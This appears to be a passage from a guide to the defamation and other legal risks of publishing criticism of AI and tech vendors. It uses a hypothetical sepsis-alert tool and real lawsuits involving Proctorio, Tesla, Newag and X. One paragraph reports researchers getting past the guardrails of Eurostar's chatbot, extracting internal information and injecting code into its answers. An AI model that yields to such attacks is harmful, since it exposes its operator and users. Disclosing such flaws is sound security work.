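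| "We don't think this tool is safe to rely on here, because it missed 33 of the 100 confirmed cases we reviewed." | An opinion and the fact behind it | The count, and that it is the real basis for the opinion |
| "The tool missed 33 of the 100 confirmed cases we reviewed." | A result from a particular set of cases | The count, and what "missed" and "confirmed" mean |

"The vendor lied" is the riskiest wording because the hospital's records contain nothing about what the vendor knew. If 25 of the 33 missed cases fall under a first-hour exclusion in the vendor's figures, the advertised rate is roughly right by the vendor's definition. The accusation would then be false, and it could damage the vendor's reputation with every hospital that heard it. The doctor would need evidence such as an internal email showing that the vendor knew the figure was wrong.

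"The tool doesn't catch 90 percent of sepsis cases" drops the accusation of dishonesty, but it still goes beyond the evidence. It sounds like a statement about every hospital, although the doctor has data from only one. It is also justified only if the vendor and the hospital counted in the same way. The doctor can fix the first problem by adding "at our hospital" and the second by asking the vendor how it arrived at 90 percent.

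The opinion about safety is much easier to defend because it gives its reason. Another doctor might look at the same 33 cases and decide that the tool is still better than nothing, so the conclusion is an opinion. But saying the tool isn't safe could also imply that it has injured someone. If the doctor has no evidence of that, it is better to write "we don't think it catches enough cases for us to rely on it".

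Stating only the count makes the smallest claim. The vendor could still dispute what counts as a missed or a confirmed case, so the doctor should define both. Even a true count can mislead, and some courts allow claims for defamation by implication, in which true statements together suggest something false. ShotSpotter made that claim too, but it failed because the company could not show that VICE intended the false meaning.

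Putting the count next to the advertisement creates that kind of implication, because readers will conclude that the advertisement is false. If the doctor knows about the exclusion, the report could say: "The tool missed 33 of the 100 confirmed cases we reviewed. In 25 of them, the patient met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, and the vendor leaves such patients out of its 90 percent figure." This is fairer to the vendor and more useful to other hospitals, which need to know that the tool may not help with patients who arrive already ill.

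The same care should go into the headline and any social media posts. A cautious paper doesn't protect a post that says "this company is killing people", particularly if the post has no link to the paper. The family also has to be careful about cause. They may be able to prove "The tool gave no alert, and our father died of sepsis" from his records. To defend "The tool killed our father", they would probably need an expert to show that an alert would have saved him.

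### What to keep before publishing

The doctor and the researcher should be able to reconstruct the count from the original records. They should keep the list of 100 cases, the rule for choosing them, the time of each alert and diagnosis, and the reason for classifying each case as caught or missed. They should also record the software version and the alert threshold. Patient records should stay on the hospital's systems, because copying them to a personal laptop could breach privacy law even if the doctor wins the defamation case.

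The vendor can change its website, so the reporter should save a dated copy of the 90 percent claim with any footnotes. Journalists who rely on court papers should keep those too, and look for the other side's filings. VICE took its account of the Williams case from a defense motion and received the documents that led to the correction only after publication.

Before publication, the reporter should send the vendor the specific finding and give it a reasonable time to answer. The reporter should keep the message and the reply, or a note that none came. A question such as "Does your 90 percent figure exclude patients diagnosed in the first hour?" is more useful than a general request for comment. If the vendor sends evidence against the allegation, the reporter has to address it, since publishing the allegation unchanged could later look like actual malice.

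Anyone who used AI in the analysis should save the prompts and outputs, along with a record of who checked them against the original documents.

Written doubts can help either side. If a colleague writes "are we sure about case 41?" and the file shows that someone reread the chart and corrected the count, the exchange is evidence of care. If nobody replied, the vendor's lawyer may quote the question in court. The reporter should answer the question before publishing, or take case 41 out of the count and say so.

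## Answering a legal threat or a lawsuit

Most disputes over a critical report begin with a lawyer's letter. Suppose the hospital doctor has published the count of 33 missed cases and a social media post saying that the vendor's 90 percent figure is false. The vendor's lawyer sends a letter demanding that the doctor delete both within seven days, apologize and promise not to repeat the claims. The letter is not a court order, so the doctor doesn't have to obey it. But the doctor shouldn't ignore it, because the vendor may have found a real mistake.

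### The first letter

Before replying, the doctor should save all the evidence. Someone who can reasonably expect a lawsuit has a duty to preserve it, and a court can penalize them for deleting it. The evidence includes the spreadsheet, the drafts and messages to colleagues, even awkward ones, so the doctor should turn off automatic deletion on any chat app. The doctor should also save a copy of the post before editing it.

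The next step is to find a lawyer who handles defamation, and to tell the hospital and any insurer. The hospital's lawyer represents the hospital, which may want to end the dispute quickly. Some reporters can get free help from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which represents journalists, or from the digital-rights groups and law school clinics that take similar cases.

The doctor and the doctor's lawyer should then consider each disputed statement separately. Suppose the vendor's lawyer says the 90 percent figure excludes the first hour, and the hospital's records confirm that this exclusion accounts for 25 of the 33 misses. The post was wrong by the vendor's definition, so the doctor should correct it where the original readers will see the correction. The count of misses was right, but the doctor can clarify it by adding the vendor's explanation. If the vendor still wants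 the count withdrawn, the doctor's lawyer can refuse and explain how the hospital defined a missed case.

A correction can reduce the damages, and some states limit what a plaintiff can recover from a publisher that corrects promptly, though those laws may cover only news organizations. A correction doesn't always prevent a lawsuit. Koi removed MeetingTV's domain from its report in February 2026, and MeetingTV sued in March. If the doctor agrees to a correction as part of a deal, the lawyer should ask for a written promise not to sue and check the vendor's terms for a non-disparagement clause.

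Sometimes a firm reply is enough. In a dispute unrelated to AI, Appin, an Indian company that Reuters had described as a hacking-for-hire business, demanded that Techdirt remove an article about its efforts to suppress the Reuters investigation. EFF wrote back to explain why Techdirt would not comply, and according to Techdirt's *Slapp stories*, the site never heard from Appin again. Other publications gave in to similar demands. Even if a vendor doesn't respond to the doctor's reply, it could still sue later, because the deadline for a defamation suit is typically one to three years, depending on the state.

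### Threats from Microsoft and Eurostar

Companies sometimes hint at criminal charges instead. In May 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published unpatched flaws in Windows, along with code for exploiting them. The case did not involve an AI product. In a post that The Stack dates to May 27, Microsoft responded that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers "and those that enable their criminal activity", as quoted by Windows Central. Many security researchers took this as a threat to anyone who published a flaw without Microsoft's agreement.

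Microsoft's complaint was serious because attackers had since used some of the flaws, according to Microsoft and the US government's cybersecurity agency, as reported by The Next Web. But the researcher claimed to have contacted Microsoft first, and said the company had revoked the account used for submitting reports. Microsoft later said it did not intend to pursue people for doing or publishing security research. According to The Record, it also admitted that some of its dealings with researchers had "fallen short", but kept the option of working with the police when someone breaks the law and harms customers. That exception may leave a researcher who publishes working attack code unsure of the company's position.

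In *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, Simpson (2026) argues that companies should keep accusations of crime out of the disclosure process unless they have evidence of malice, harm and unlawful access. Simpson, a former federal prosecutor, recalls that in 2020 the mobile voting company Voatz rejected MIT researchers' findings of flaws in its app and, according to some of those involved, reported a researcher to the FBI. A reporter who hears from the police needs a criminal defense lawyer before answering any questions.

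The British security firm Pen Test Partners found that it could get past the guardrails of the train operator Eurostar's customer chatbot, extract internal system information and insert its own code into the chatbot's answers. It reported the flaws on June 11, 2025, and got no reply. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that the firm reached Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn after a month of chasing. Pen Test Partners says a Eurostar security executive then suggested that the firm's attempts to draw attention to the problem could look like blackmail.

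Eurostar had apparently outsourced its reporting process just as the email arrived, and at first said it had no record of the report. It later acknowledged overlooking the email and fixed at least some of the flaws, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that the company also maintained that the chatbot was not connected to customer accounts and that no data was at risk.

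Pen Test Partners answered that blackmail requires a threat and that it had made none. That answer is easier to give if the reporter has never mentioned payment or a job in the same conversation as a publication date. "We plan to publish on September 1 and would welcome your comments" is a normal notice, but "We'll hold off if you hire us" could look like extortion, even if the flaw is real.

### When the vendor sues

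A defendant sued in federal court usually has 21 days to respond after receiving the complaint, while state deadlines vary. If the doctor does not respond in time, the vendor can win by default, even with a weak case.

The doctor's lawyer might begin with an ordinary motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. A complaint fails if, for example, it challenges only an opinion whose factual basis the doctor disclosed.

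If the vendor sued in state court, the lawyer also has to decide whether to move the case to federal court. This is sometimes possible if the two sides come from different states and the claim is for more than $75,000, though usually not if the vendor sued in the doctor's home state. The deadline is generally 30 days, and the Supreme Court ruled in April 2026 that judges cannot extend it for reasons of fairness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Procedure at the Supreme Court* (2026). Moving the case may get the doctor away from a court that favors a local company, but the doctor can also lose some of the protection that state law gives to critics.

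### How an anti-SLAPP motion works

Most of that protection comes from anti-SLAPP laws. A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a lawsuit that a company or person brings to silence a critic through cost and delay. The critic can file an anti-SLAPP motion to have the lawsuit dismissed early, and if it succeeds, the party that sued often has to pay the critic's legal fees. The doctor would not have to prove that the vendor meant to silence anyone.

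Under California's law, one of the best known, the court considers whether the claim arises from protected conduct and whether the plaintiff has established a probability of success (O'Melveny, 2025). The doctor has to show the first part, which should be easy for a public statement about the safety of a medical tool. The vendor then has to show the second, which requires a legally valid claim and enough evidence to support a verdict if a jury believed it. The vendor doesn't have to show that it will probably win, despite the word "probability". If it can't meet this standard, the judge strikes the claim.

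Filing the motion normally pauses discovery, the stage in which each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. The pause saves the doctor a lot of money, but it can be unfair to a vendor with a good case. A vendor that has to prove actual malice needs evidence of what the doctor believed, and the best evidence may be in the doctor's messages. California judges can therefore allow some discovery if the vendor shows good cause.

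A defendant who wins the motion recovers reasonable legal fees from the plaintiff. This is a major exception to the American rule that each side pays its own lawyers, and it makes it easier for someone with little money to find a lawyer. A defendant who files a frivolous motion may have to pay the plaintiff's fees. In state court, a defendant can appeal immediately if the judge denies the motion, and the case generally stops during the appeal.

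Other states' laws differ in what speech they cover and how much the plaintiff must show. Delaware, where ShotSpotter sued VICE, adopted a version of a national model law only in September 2025, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

### The end of immediate appeals

A federal judge in California largely rejected IPVM's anti-SLAPP motion in late 2020. IPVM used its right to appeal immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and won in 2022. Charlie Hogle, one of its lawyers, said immediate appeals can spare journalists a "painstaking and expensive" discovery process.

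On October 9, 2025, in *Gopher Media v. Melone*, eleven Ninth Circuit judges unanimously held that a defendant in federal court cannot immediately appeal the denial of a California anti-SLAPP motion. The decision overturned a rule the court had followed since 2003, so a reviewer in IPVM's position could no longer count on an immediate appeal. Jenner & Block's *An Erie October Surprise* explains that the case arose from a dispute over parking spaces at a San Diego pizzeria.

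Federal appeals courts normally wait until a case is over before hearing an appeal. They make an exception for an order that finally settles an important issue separate from the merits and could not be corrected on a later appeal. The Ninth Circuit decided that anti-SLAPP denials do not qualify. To rule on IPVM's motion, for instance, a judge had to consider whether the reviews were false, which was also the main question in the lawsuit. An appeals court can correct a mistake on that question after the final judgment, although by then the reviewer will have paid for discovery and perhaps a trial.

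*No Fast SLAPP for This Gopher*, by Ball, Melcher and colleagues, notes one other route to an early appeal. The trial judge can certify a question, but the appeals court must also agree to hear it, so a reviewer can't rely on this route. Within weeks of the ruling, David Lee Henry, a screenwriter fighting MGM over the film *Road House*, dropped an anti-SLAPP appeal because of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Road House’ Writer Abandons Appeal to Toss MGM Counterclaim* (2025).

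The Supreme Court declined to review *Gopher Media* on June 15, 2026. In February, in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, it had refused to let a government contractor appeal immediately. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Court distinguished a defense to liability, for which an appeal can wait, from a right not to face trial. *GEO Group* did not involve an anti-SLAPP law, but the distinction probably makes it harder to restore immediate appeals for motions that depend on whether a statement was false.

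### State protections in federal court

Federal courts apply state law to a claim such as defamation but follow their own procedures. Anti-SLAPP laws are a mixture of both, and the appeals courts disagree about what to do with them. Vockrodt and Brook (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, describe three approaches. The federal appeals courts for the District of Columbia and for the Second, Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, which include New York, Texas and Florida, have refused to apply the special motions in the laws they considered. The First Circuit, in New England, has applied one as written. The Ninth Circuit keeps the fees but has replaced much of the rest with federal rules:

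| | California state court | Federal court in California |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor must show | A valid claim with enough evidence behind it | What an ordinary federal motion would require at that stage |
| Deadline for the motion | Usually 60 days after the defendant receives the complaint | Federal deadlines |
| Discovery | Pauses automatically, with exceptions | No automatic pause |
| Fees if the defendant wins | The vendor pays | The vendor pays |
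| Appeal if the motion fails | Immediate | Normally after the final judgment |

Even the law's fee provision may eventually stop applying in federal court. Four judges in *Gopher Media* thought the law should not apply there at all. They described the fee provision as "all that really remains" of it in federal court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again*. The full court left open whether the law should apply there.

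The Supreme Court gave those judges a new argument in *Berk v. Choy*, decided on January 20, 2026. Delaware requires patients who sue for malpractice to file an expert's statement supporting their claim. The Court held that this requirement can't apply in federal court, because the federal rules call for only a short statement of the claim at the outset, without evidence. *How Berk v. Choy validates 25 years of Ninth Circuit dissents* (Ehrlich, 2026) argues that the same reasoning applies to California's anti-SLAPP law, which also makes plaintiffs support their case early.

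*Berk* did not mention anti-SLAPP laws, and it has not yet ended their use in California's federal courts. *Brief in Opposition* (Schnitzer, Randazza and colleagues, 2026) reports that a federal judge there held in March 2026 that *Berk* had not directly overruled the Ninth Circuit's precedents. *Berk* may also matter less for the Ninth Circuit's version of the law, which already judges the claim by federal standards and then adds the fees. Whether a state can add those fees is a different question from whether it can require evidence with the complaint.

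The Ninth Circuit applied Nevada's law in this way a month after *Berk*. Dale Buczkowski, who sells business coaching, had sued the YouTuber Spencer Cornelia over interviews questioning the business. Cornelia won under the ordinary federal rules, and the court held that this victory also satisfied the part of Nevada's test that concerns the strength of the plaintiff's claims, so he could seek fees. Buczkowski asked the Supreme Court to decide whether such laws apply in federal court, but it declined to hear the case on October 5, 2026 (*Wealthy, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Spencer Cornelia, et al*, 2026). That refusal did not settle the question, so the disagreement continues.

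Whether a state's protections apply in federal court also depends on the details of its law. Schnitzer and colleagues, who represented Cornelia, point out that the Second Circuit accepted Nevada's immunity and fee provisions in 2014, although it later rejected California's law. In *Paucek v. Shaulis*, a technology executive sued a blogger who had called him a "consummate con man", and a federal judge found that only some provisions of New Jersey's law conflicted with the federal rules. A doctor with strong protection in state court should therefore find out which protections would still apply in federal court before moving the case there. A vendor can make the same comparison when it decides where to sue.

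### If the early motions fail

Discovery is expensive and potentially embarrassing for both sides. The vendor can ask for the doctor's drafts and messages, including any in which a colleague doubted the count. The doctor can ask for the validation study behind the 90 percent figure and for complaints from other hospitals. Those records might prove the doctor right, though the judge may order both sides to keep them confidential. A vendor with damaging records may prefer to settle at this point.

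After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Byrne defeated Coomer's claim this way. If the judge denies the request, a jury usually decides whether the statement was false, how careful the doctor was and what damages to award.

Most cases settle before then, though a settlement that costs the doctor nothing may still include a promise never to discuss the tool again.

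### Lawsuits that don't allege defamation

A vendor that can't prove a statement false may sue over how the critic obtained or shared the evidence. Proctorio sells software that uses AI to watch students during online exams. In 2020 Ian Linkletter, who worked at the University of British Columbia, criticized it on Twitter and linked to the company's instructional videos on YouTube. The videos were unlisted, so they didn't appear in search results, but anyone with the link could watch them. Proctorio sued for copyright infringement and misuse of confidential information, and obtained a temporary injunction, a court order limiting what he could share.

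Proctorio did not have to show that Linkletter had said anything false. In 2022, a judge refused to dismiss the case under British Columbia's law against lawsuits that suppress public debate, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2023. The two sides settled in November 2025. Neither paid the other, but the injunction became permanent, so Linkletter can't post Proctorio's help center or instructional materials. Linkletter can still criticize the company and says public information is enough for that.

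Linkletter said the defense used up his life savings "ten times over", according to Slashdot's *Proctorio Settles Curious Lawsuit With Librarian Who Shared Public YouTube Videos*. About 900 donors and a university staff union contributed tens of thousands of dollars, and a law firm worked for free in the last year. Companies have a legitimate interest in controlling their training materials, but this lawsuit took five years and a great deal of money to settle who could share help videos.

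In 2020 Erik Johnson, a student at Miami University in Ohio, posted tweets criticizing how Proctorio's software worked, with links to excerpts of its code. Without going to court, Proctorio got Twitter to remove the tweets by sending takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, though Twitter later restored them. Johnson sued Proctorio in 2021 with EFF's help, arguing that quoting the code was fair use, and the two sides settled in 2022.

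A platform that receives a copyright takedown notice has a strong incentive to remove the material, because removal protects it from liability. The poster can send a counter-notice, and the platform can restore the post after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. But the poster has to give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, which may deter an anonymous reporter.

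X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023, relying mainly on contract law. CCDH, a nonprofit, had published research accusing X of tolerating hate speech and disinformation. X claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by scraping, or automatically collecting, posts, and sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost.

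Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, partly under California's anti-SLAPP law, and concluded that X was trying to punish CCDH for its criticism. The Knight First Amendment Institute and other groups had argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover for reputational damage alone. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which appears not to have issued a reported decision since.

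The ruling would help a researcher whose only harm to an AI vendor came from publishing accurate results. It would help less if the vendor could show another loss, such as the cost of handling a large number of automated queries.

### What a defense costs

Suppose an anti-SLAPP motion costs the doctor $60,000 and has a 70 percent chance of success. If it fails, the rest of the case costs another $400,000, and the doctor recovers nothing. These figures are invented and leave out damages. Without fee recovery, the doctor always pays $60,000 and has a 30 percent chance of paying $400,000 more, so the expected cost is $180,000. If the doctor recovers the full $60,000 when the motion succeeds, there is a 70 percent chance of paying nothing and a 30 percent chance of paying $460,000, so the expected cost is $138,000.

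Good public figures on these costs are scarce. The lawyers in the Cornelia case mentioned fees of $600,000, but Schnitzer and colleagues call that figure a "litigation position", and no court had awarded it when they wrote in August 2026. It covers years of work, including an appeal, so it can't replace the invented cost of a single motion, but it does suggest that a total of $460,000 is not absurdly high.

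The right to an immediate appeal can considerably change a doctor's expected cost. Suppose an appeal costs $80,000 and reverses 40 percent of denials, and a doctor who wins it recovers all fees so far. The doctor has an 18 percent chance of losing both the motion and the appeal, and of paying $540,000. The expected cost falls from $138,000 without an appeal to $97,200 with one. If appeals succeeded only 10 percent of the time, the expected cost with an appeal would be $145,800, so a doctor with a weak case would do better not to appeal.

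Most reports never lead to a lawsuit, but a 2 percent chance of one still adds an expected cost of $3,600 without fee recovery, or $2,760 with it. A journalist whose job is to publish may accept that cost, especially if an employer pays it. The doctor earns nothing from the report, and most of the benefit goes to patients at other hospitals, so any cost gives the doctor a financial reason to stay silent.

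The average also does not show the outcome the doctor is likely to fear most, a $460,000 bill. With a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit and a 30 percent chance of losing the motion, the doctor has a 1 in 167 chance of facing that bill. Fee recovery for a successful motion does not reduce this risk.

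## Publishing where other countries' laws apply

A vendor that sells its sepsis tool in both London and Chicago may be able to choose where to sue the doctor. In London, the doctor could not use an American state's anti-SLAPP law, and the rules on proof and costs would also be different.

Courts in many countries treat an online statement as published wherever someone reads it. The High Court of Australia took this view in *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), which let a Melbourne businessman sue an American publisher in Australia over an article on its website. Within the European Union, a company can generally sue a European person or business over an online statement in the country where the suing company does most of its business, and claim its whole loss there.

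Australia stops most companies with ten or more employees from suing for defamation, so a large AI vendor would have to bring a different claim there, such as injurious falsehood, which resembles trade libel. England abolished criminal libel in 2010, but defamation is still a crime in some other countries. Poland's criminal code allows up to a year in prison for defaming a person or company through the mass media, and China can jail people who invent and spread falsehoods that seriously damage a company's commercial reputation.

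### English defamation law

Under the Defamation Act 2013, which covers England and Wales, anyone who sues must show that the statement caused serious harm to their reputation or is likely to. A company that trades for profit must show that the harm has caused serious financial loss or is likely to. In *Lachaux v. Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants must prove the harm from the facts and can't rely only on how damaging the words sound. The sepsis vendor might produce an email from a hospital that cancelled its order after reading the doctor's post. If no customer reacted or seemed likely to, the claim would probably fail.

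If a vendor can show such a loss in England, the doctor has to prove that the statement is substantially true, whereas in the United States the vendor would usually have to prove that it is false. This matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the doctor wrote that the 90 percent figure was wrong, and the judge can't tell how the vendor counted its cases. An American court would generally rule for the doctor, but in England the defense of truth would fail.

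The doctor might still have a defense of honest opinion. It applies if the statement is recognizably an opinion, indicates its basis, and expresses a view that an honest person could have held on the facts at the time. The vendor can defeat this defense by showing that the doctor didn't hold the opinion. A separate public interest defense can protect writers who reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest, even if the statement turns out to be wrong. But a doctor who never asked the vendor about its figure might struggle to show that this belief was reasonable.

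The public interest defense can stop applying while a statement is still online. In a 2019 talk, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr made a claim about the businessman Arron Banks and Russia. The trial judge upheld her defense only up to April 2020, when the Electoral Commission accepted that there was no evidence of crimes by Banks. The talk stayed online, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal held that its publication after that date had caused Banks serious harm, for which he received £35,000. So a doctor who posts in March and learns about the vendor's first-hour exclusion in June should correct the post or take it down.

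The researcher gets more protection by publishing in a journal. English law protects peer-reviewed statements in scientific and academic journals unless the author acted with malice, and the protection extends to fair and accurate summaries.

A doctor who lives in the United States can also argue that the case doesn't belong in England. An English court can hear a claim against someone who lives outside the UK only if England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place for it. If 5,000 Americans and 200 people in England read the post, the vendor would probably struggle to show that.

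The loser in an English case normally pays much of the winner's legal costs. Suppose each side spends $400,000 and the winner recovers 70 percent of that. The doctor would pay $120,000 after winning, or $680,000 plus damages after losing. If each side paid its own lawyers, the doctor's legal bill would be $400,000 either way. Leaving damages aside, the English rule is cheaper on average for a doctor with a better than even chance of winning, but it adds $280,000 to the bill if the doctor loses.

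### Tesla's lawsuits in China

Proving a statement true is especially difficult when the manufacturer holds the data. In CBS News' *Tesla has sued customers and journalists in China*, the Associated Press (AP) reported in February 2025 that Tesla had sued at least six car owners, six bloggers and two media outlets in China over four years. Tesla won all eleven cases in which the AP could find a verdict. The owners' complaints mostly concerned brakes, not AI. But much of the evidence was in the car's computer, as it might be in a dispute over driving software.

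In February 2021 Zhang Yazhou's father crashed her Tesla Model 3 into two cars and a concrete barrier. Traffic police blamed him for following too closely, but Zhang said the brakes had failed and asked Tesla for the full data from before the crash. Tesla refused. That April she climbed onto a display car at the Shanghai auto show and shouted about the brakes, and police detained her for five days. Under pressure from regulators, Tesla released data and said it showed that the car had been traveling at nearly 120 kilometers per hour and that the brakes had worked. The data covered one minute, according to TechNode's *Woman who protested atop Tesla car at auto show loses lawsuit* (2023).

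Zhang sued Tesla over an executive's comments about her and over its release of her data, and lost both cases. Tesla sued her for 5 million yuan. In May 2024 a Shanghai court ordered her to apologize and pay 172,275 yuan, or about $23,800 (CnEVPost, 2024). She could not prove that the brakes had failed, and the court held that she had gone beyond reasonable, factual criticism. She lost her appeal on July 11, 2025, and failed to get a retrial in June 2026, according to National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), *特斯拉“车顶维权”女车主再审申请被驳回* (2026).

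In September 2025, two months after Zhang lost the appeal, a Beijing court relied on consumers' right to information to order Tesla to give her the complete data for the thirty minutes before the crash. Tesla appealed the order, and there appears to be no reported result yet. The courts had already ruled that her accusation lacked a factual basis before she had the data that might have tested it.

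The missing data may not have helped Zhang. The police finding and the one-minute log both suggested that the brakes had not failed, and 每日经济新闻 reports that forensic examiners found causes unrelated to the car in several later crashes that owners had blamed on brake failure. An official assessment put Tesla's lost orders from the protest at more than 170 million yuan, about a thousand times what Zhang had to pay. She told the newspaper that the litigation had cost her more than 800,000 yuan, over four times the damages.

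Another owner, surnamed Li, lost to Tesla because of an inspection of her car. According to *中國特斯拉二審獲勝訴,車頂維權人士須公開道歉與賠償*, the trial court rejected Tesla's claim against her, partly because the company had not inspected the car. On appeal, an inspection supported Tesla, and the court ordered Li to apologize and to pay 2,000 yuan plus the cost of the inspection.

Tesla may have won all eleven of its suits because it sues only when its logs are favorable, so the wins don't prove that the courts were biased. But owners who sued Tesla over safety, quality or contract disputes won only nine of the 81 judgments the AP found. Two Shanghai journalists also told the AP about an unwritten rule against critical coverage of Tesla. The Shanghai High People's Court replied that judgments followed fair trials based on the facts.

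Like the patient's family, a driver without the logs takes less legal risk by describing what happened than by naming a cause. But the logs could contradict even a description such as "I pressed the brake and the car didn't slow down". Tesla cited a technical review to argue that Chen Junyi, an owner who blamed his brakes for a crash, had been accelerating. A court ordered him to pay 50,000 yuan.

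### A test of unlocked driving software

A more recent dispute does involve AI. In November 2026 the Chinese outlet First Electric Network published a road test of FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Tesla's lawyers said the outlet had illegally unlocked features that were not available on those cars in China. They demanded that the outlet stop testing, delete all its coverage and the readers' comments, supply the cars' identification numbers within 48 hours, and promise in writing not to crack the software again, according to 刘's *因FSD破解测试收到特斯拉法务发函警告！第一电动网CEO回应* (2026). They threatened that Tesla would otherwise go to the police and sue over damage to its brand, according to 凤凰网's *第一电动网CEO回应特斯拉指控* (2026).

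The outlet's findings were mixed. Its chief executive, Pang Yicheng, called the software's basic driving the best in the world, but estimated that it drove less than 1,000 kilometers between critical interventions. Tesla's demands would remove the praise along with the criticism, because Tesla mainly objected to how the outlet had got the software running. Tesla also cited Chinese rules from June 2026 setting requirements for online product tests, including the tester's qualifications, the choice of samples and the truth of the content.

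*特斯拉FSD破解引风波* (白, 2026) accepts that getting around Tesla's lock may infringe copyright and that testing an unapproved version on public roads is legally doubtful. But it also criticizes Tesla for selling FSD packages in China as long as seven years ago without delivering the full features. In South Korea, police referred 80 people to prosecutors in October 2026 for allegedly activating FSD with unauthorized devices. Testing only the version that Tesla offers locally would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't show how the newer software handles local roads.

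### Newag's trains

Researchers in Poland had direct access to the software they criticized, but the manufacturer sued them anyway. SPS, a train repair company, could not restart trains made by Newag after servicing them, so it hired the security research group Dragon Sector. In December 2023 the researchers said publicly that the trains' software, which was not AI, contained locks that disabled the trains. They said the triggers included the train's location, replaced parts, long inactivity and, in one case, a date. Newag denied adding anything that caused intentional failures and called the accusation slander by a competitor.

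Newag sued in June 2024 for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and again in September for defamation and unfair competition, according to disclose.io's archive *Research Threats*. Krechetov and Savenkova (2024), in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, report that the first suit, filed in Warsaw, also alleged defamation. Newag put the damage to its reputation at €1.37 million, according to Railway Supply's *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains* (2024). Newag also admitted that the researchers had not modified the trains' software, according to mjd.id.au (2024). That rules out one explanation for the locks but doesn't establish who wrote them or why. Both lawsuits were still pending in May 2025, and no ruling appears to have been reported since.

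Dragon Sector could study Newag's software directly, whereas Zhang had to rely on data that Tesla chose to release. But studying the software gave Newag grounds for a copyright claim. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a lawful buyer may decompile a program (convert it back into readable code) to correct errors. The ruling could help the researchers if a court regards the locks as errors.

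Elsewhere in Europe, researchers have faced criminal cases. A German court fined a programmer €3,000 in 2024 after he found a flaw in a company's software while working for one of its customers. In Malta, police searched the homes of students who had told the app company FreeHour about a flaw in 2022. FreeHour said it reported them, on legal advice, because their email had mentioned a possible reward and a 90-day deadline.

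### The EU directive on abusive lawsuits

In 2024 the EU adopted a directive against SLAPPs, which member states had to write into national law by May 7, 2026. A defendant can ask the court to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and the company that sued then has to show why the case should continue. The court can also make the company set aside money for the defendant's costs, and can penalize it for an abusive lawsuit.

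The directive covers only civil cases with cross-border implications, according to MFRR, a European press-freedom project. The EU based it on its power over judicial cooperation between countries, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Italian and EU Norms*. A case is domestic if both sides are based in the country where the court sits and everything else relevant happened there. A Polish company's suit against Polish researchers in Warsaw might therefore fall outside the directive, though the researchers could point out that they presented their findings in Germany. The directive would not have helped the German programmer or the Maltese students, because their cases were criminal.

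Most states missed the deadline. The table combines the survey by van Houtert and Pasqua (2026), in *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline*, with the list in EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026):

| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Final law by the deadline | Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia, Sweden |
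| Parliament had approved a law that was not yet in force | Finland |
| Draft law in May, but no Commission proceedings in July | Belgium, Croatia, Estonia, Poland |
| European Commission opened proceedings on July 15 | Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain |
| Not bound by the directive | Denmark |

The Commission acted against states that had not reported complete measures, so the four with drafts may have finished their laws by July. Others may have done so since. The laws will also differ in strength. The Dutch bill changed only the civil procedure rule on security for costs, while German lawmakers were debating whether to protect defendants in purely domestic cases too.

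The directive also covers some lawsuits outside the EU. eucrim's *Anti-SLAPP Directive Published* explains that member states must refuse to enforce judgments from non-EU countries in suits that are manifestly unfounded or abusive. If an American vendor brings an abusive suit in the United States against a researcher who lives in France, the researcher can seek compensation in a French court.

### Collecting a foreign judgment in the United States

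If a vendor wins a libel case in London but the doctor's savings are in the United States, the vendor will usually need an American court to enforce the judgment, and the SPEECH Act of 2010 makes that difficult. Congress passed the law after a Saudi businessman won an English libel judgment against the American writer Rachel Ehrenfeld, whose book had sold 23 copies in England.

Under the Act, an American court can enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as the US Constitution and the law of the court's own state, or if the defendant would also have lost under those American rules. The foreign court's jurisdiction over the defendant must also have met American standards of due process. The vendor has to prove that the judgment meets these conditions. A doctor who successfully resists enforcement normally recovers legal fees. The doctor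 can also ask an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable without waiting for the vendor to try to collect.

If the doctor lost in England only because nobody could establish how the vendor had counted its cases, an American court would probably refuse to enforce the judgment. It might well enforce a judgment if the vendor had proved that the doctor invented the 33 missed cases. In *Trout Point Lodge v. Handshoe* (2013), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Canadian judgment against a Mississippi blogger who had not defended the case there. The lodge and its owners had not shown that they would have won under American law.

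The Act covers defamation and similar claims about speech. It probably wouldn't block a judgment based only on copyright or confidential information, which were the claims Proctorio brought in Canada. It also doesn't stop the vendor from collecting abroad. A doctor with no property in England might decide to let the vendor win there by default, but a university with a London campus or a publisher with British sales has assets that an English court can reach.

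## Choosing where to send the report

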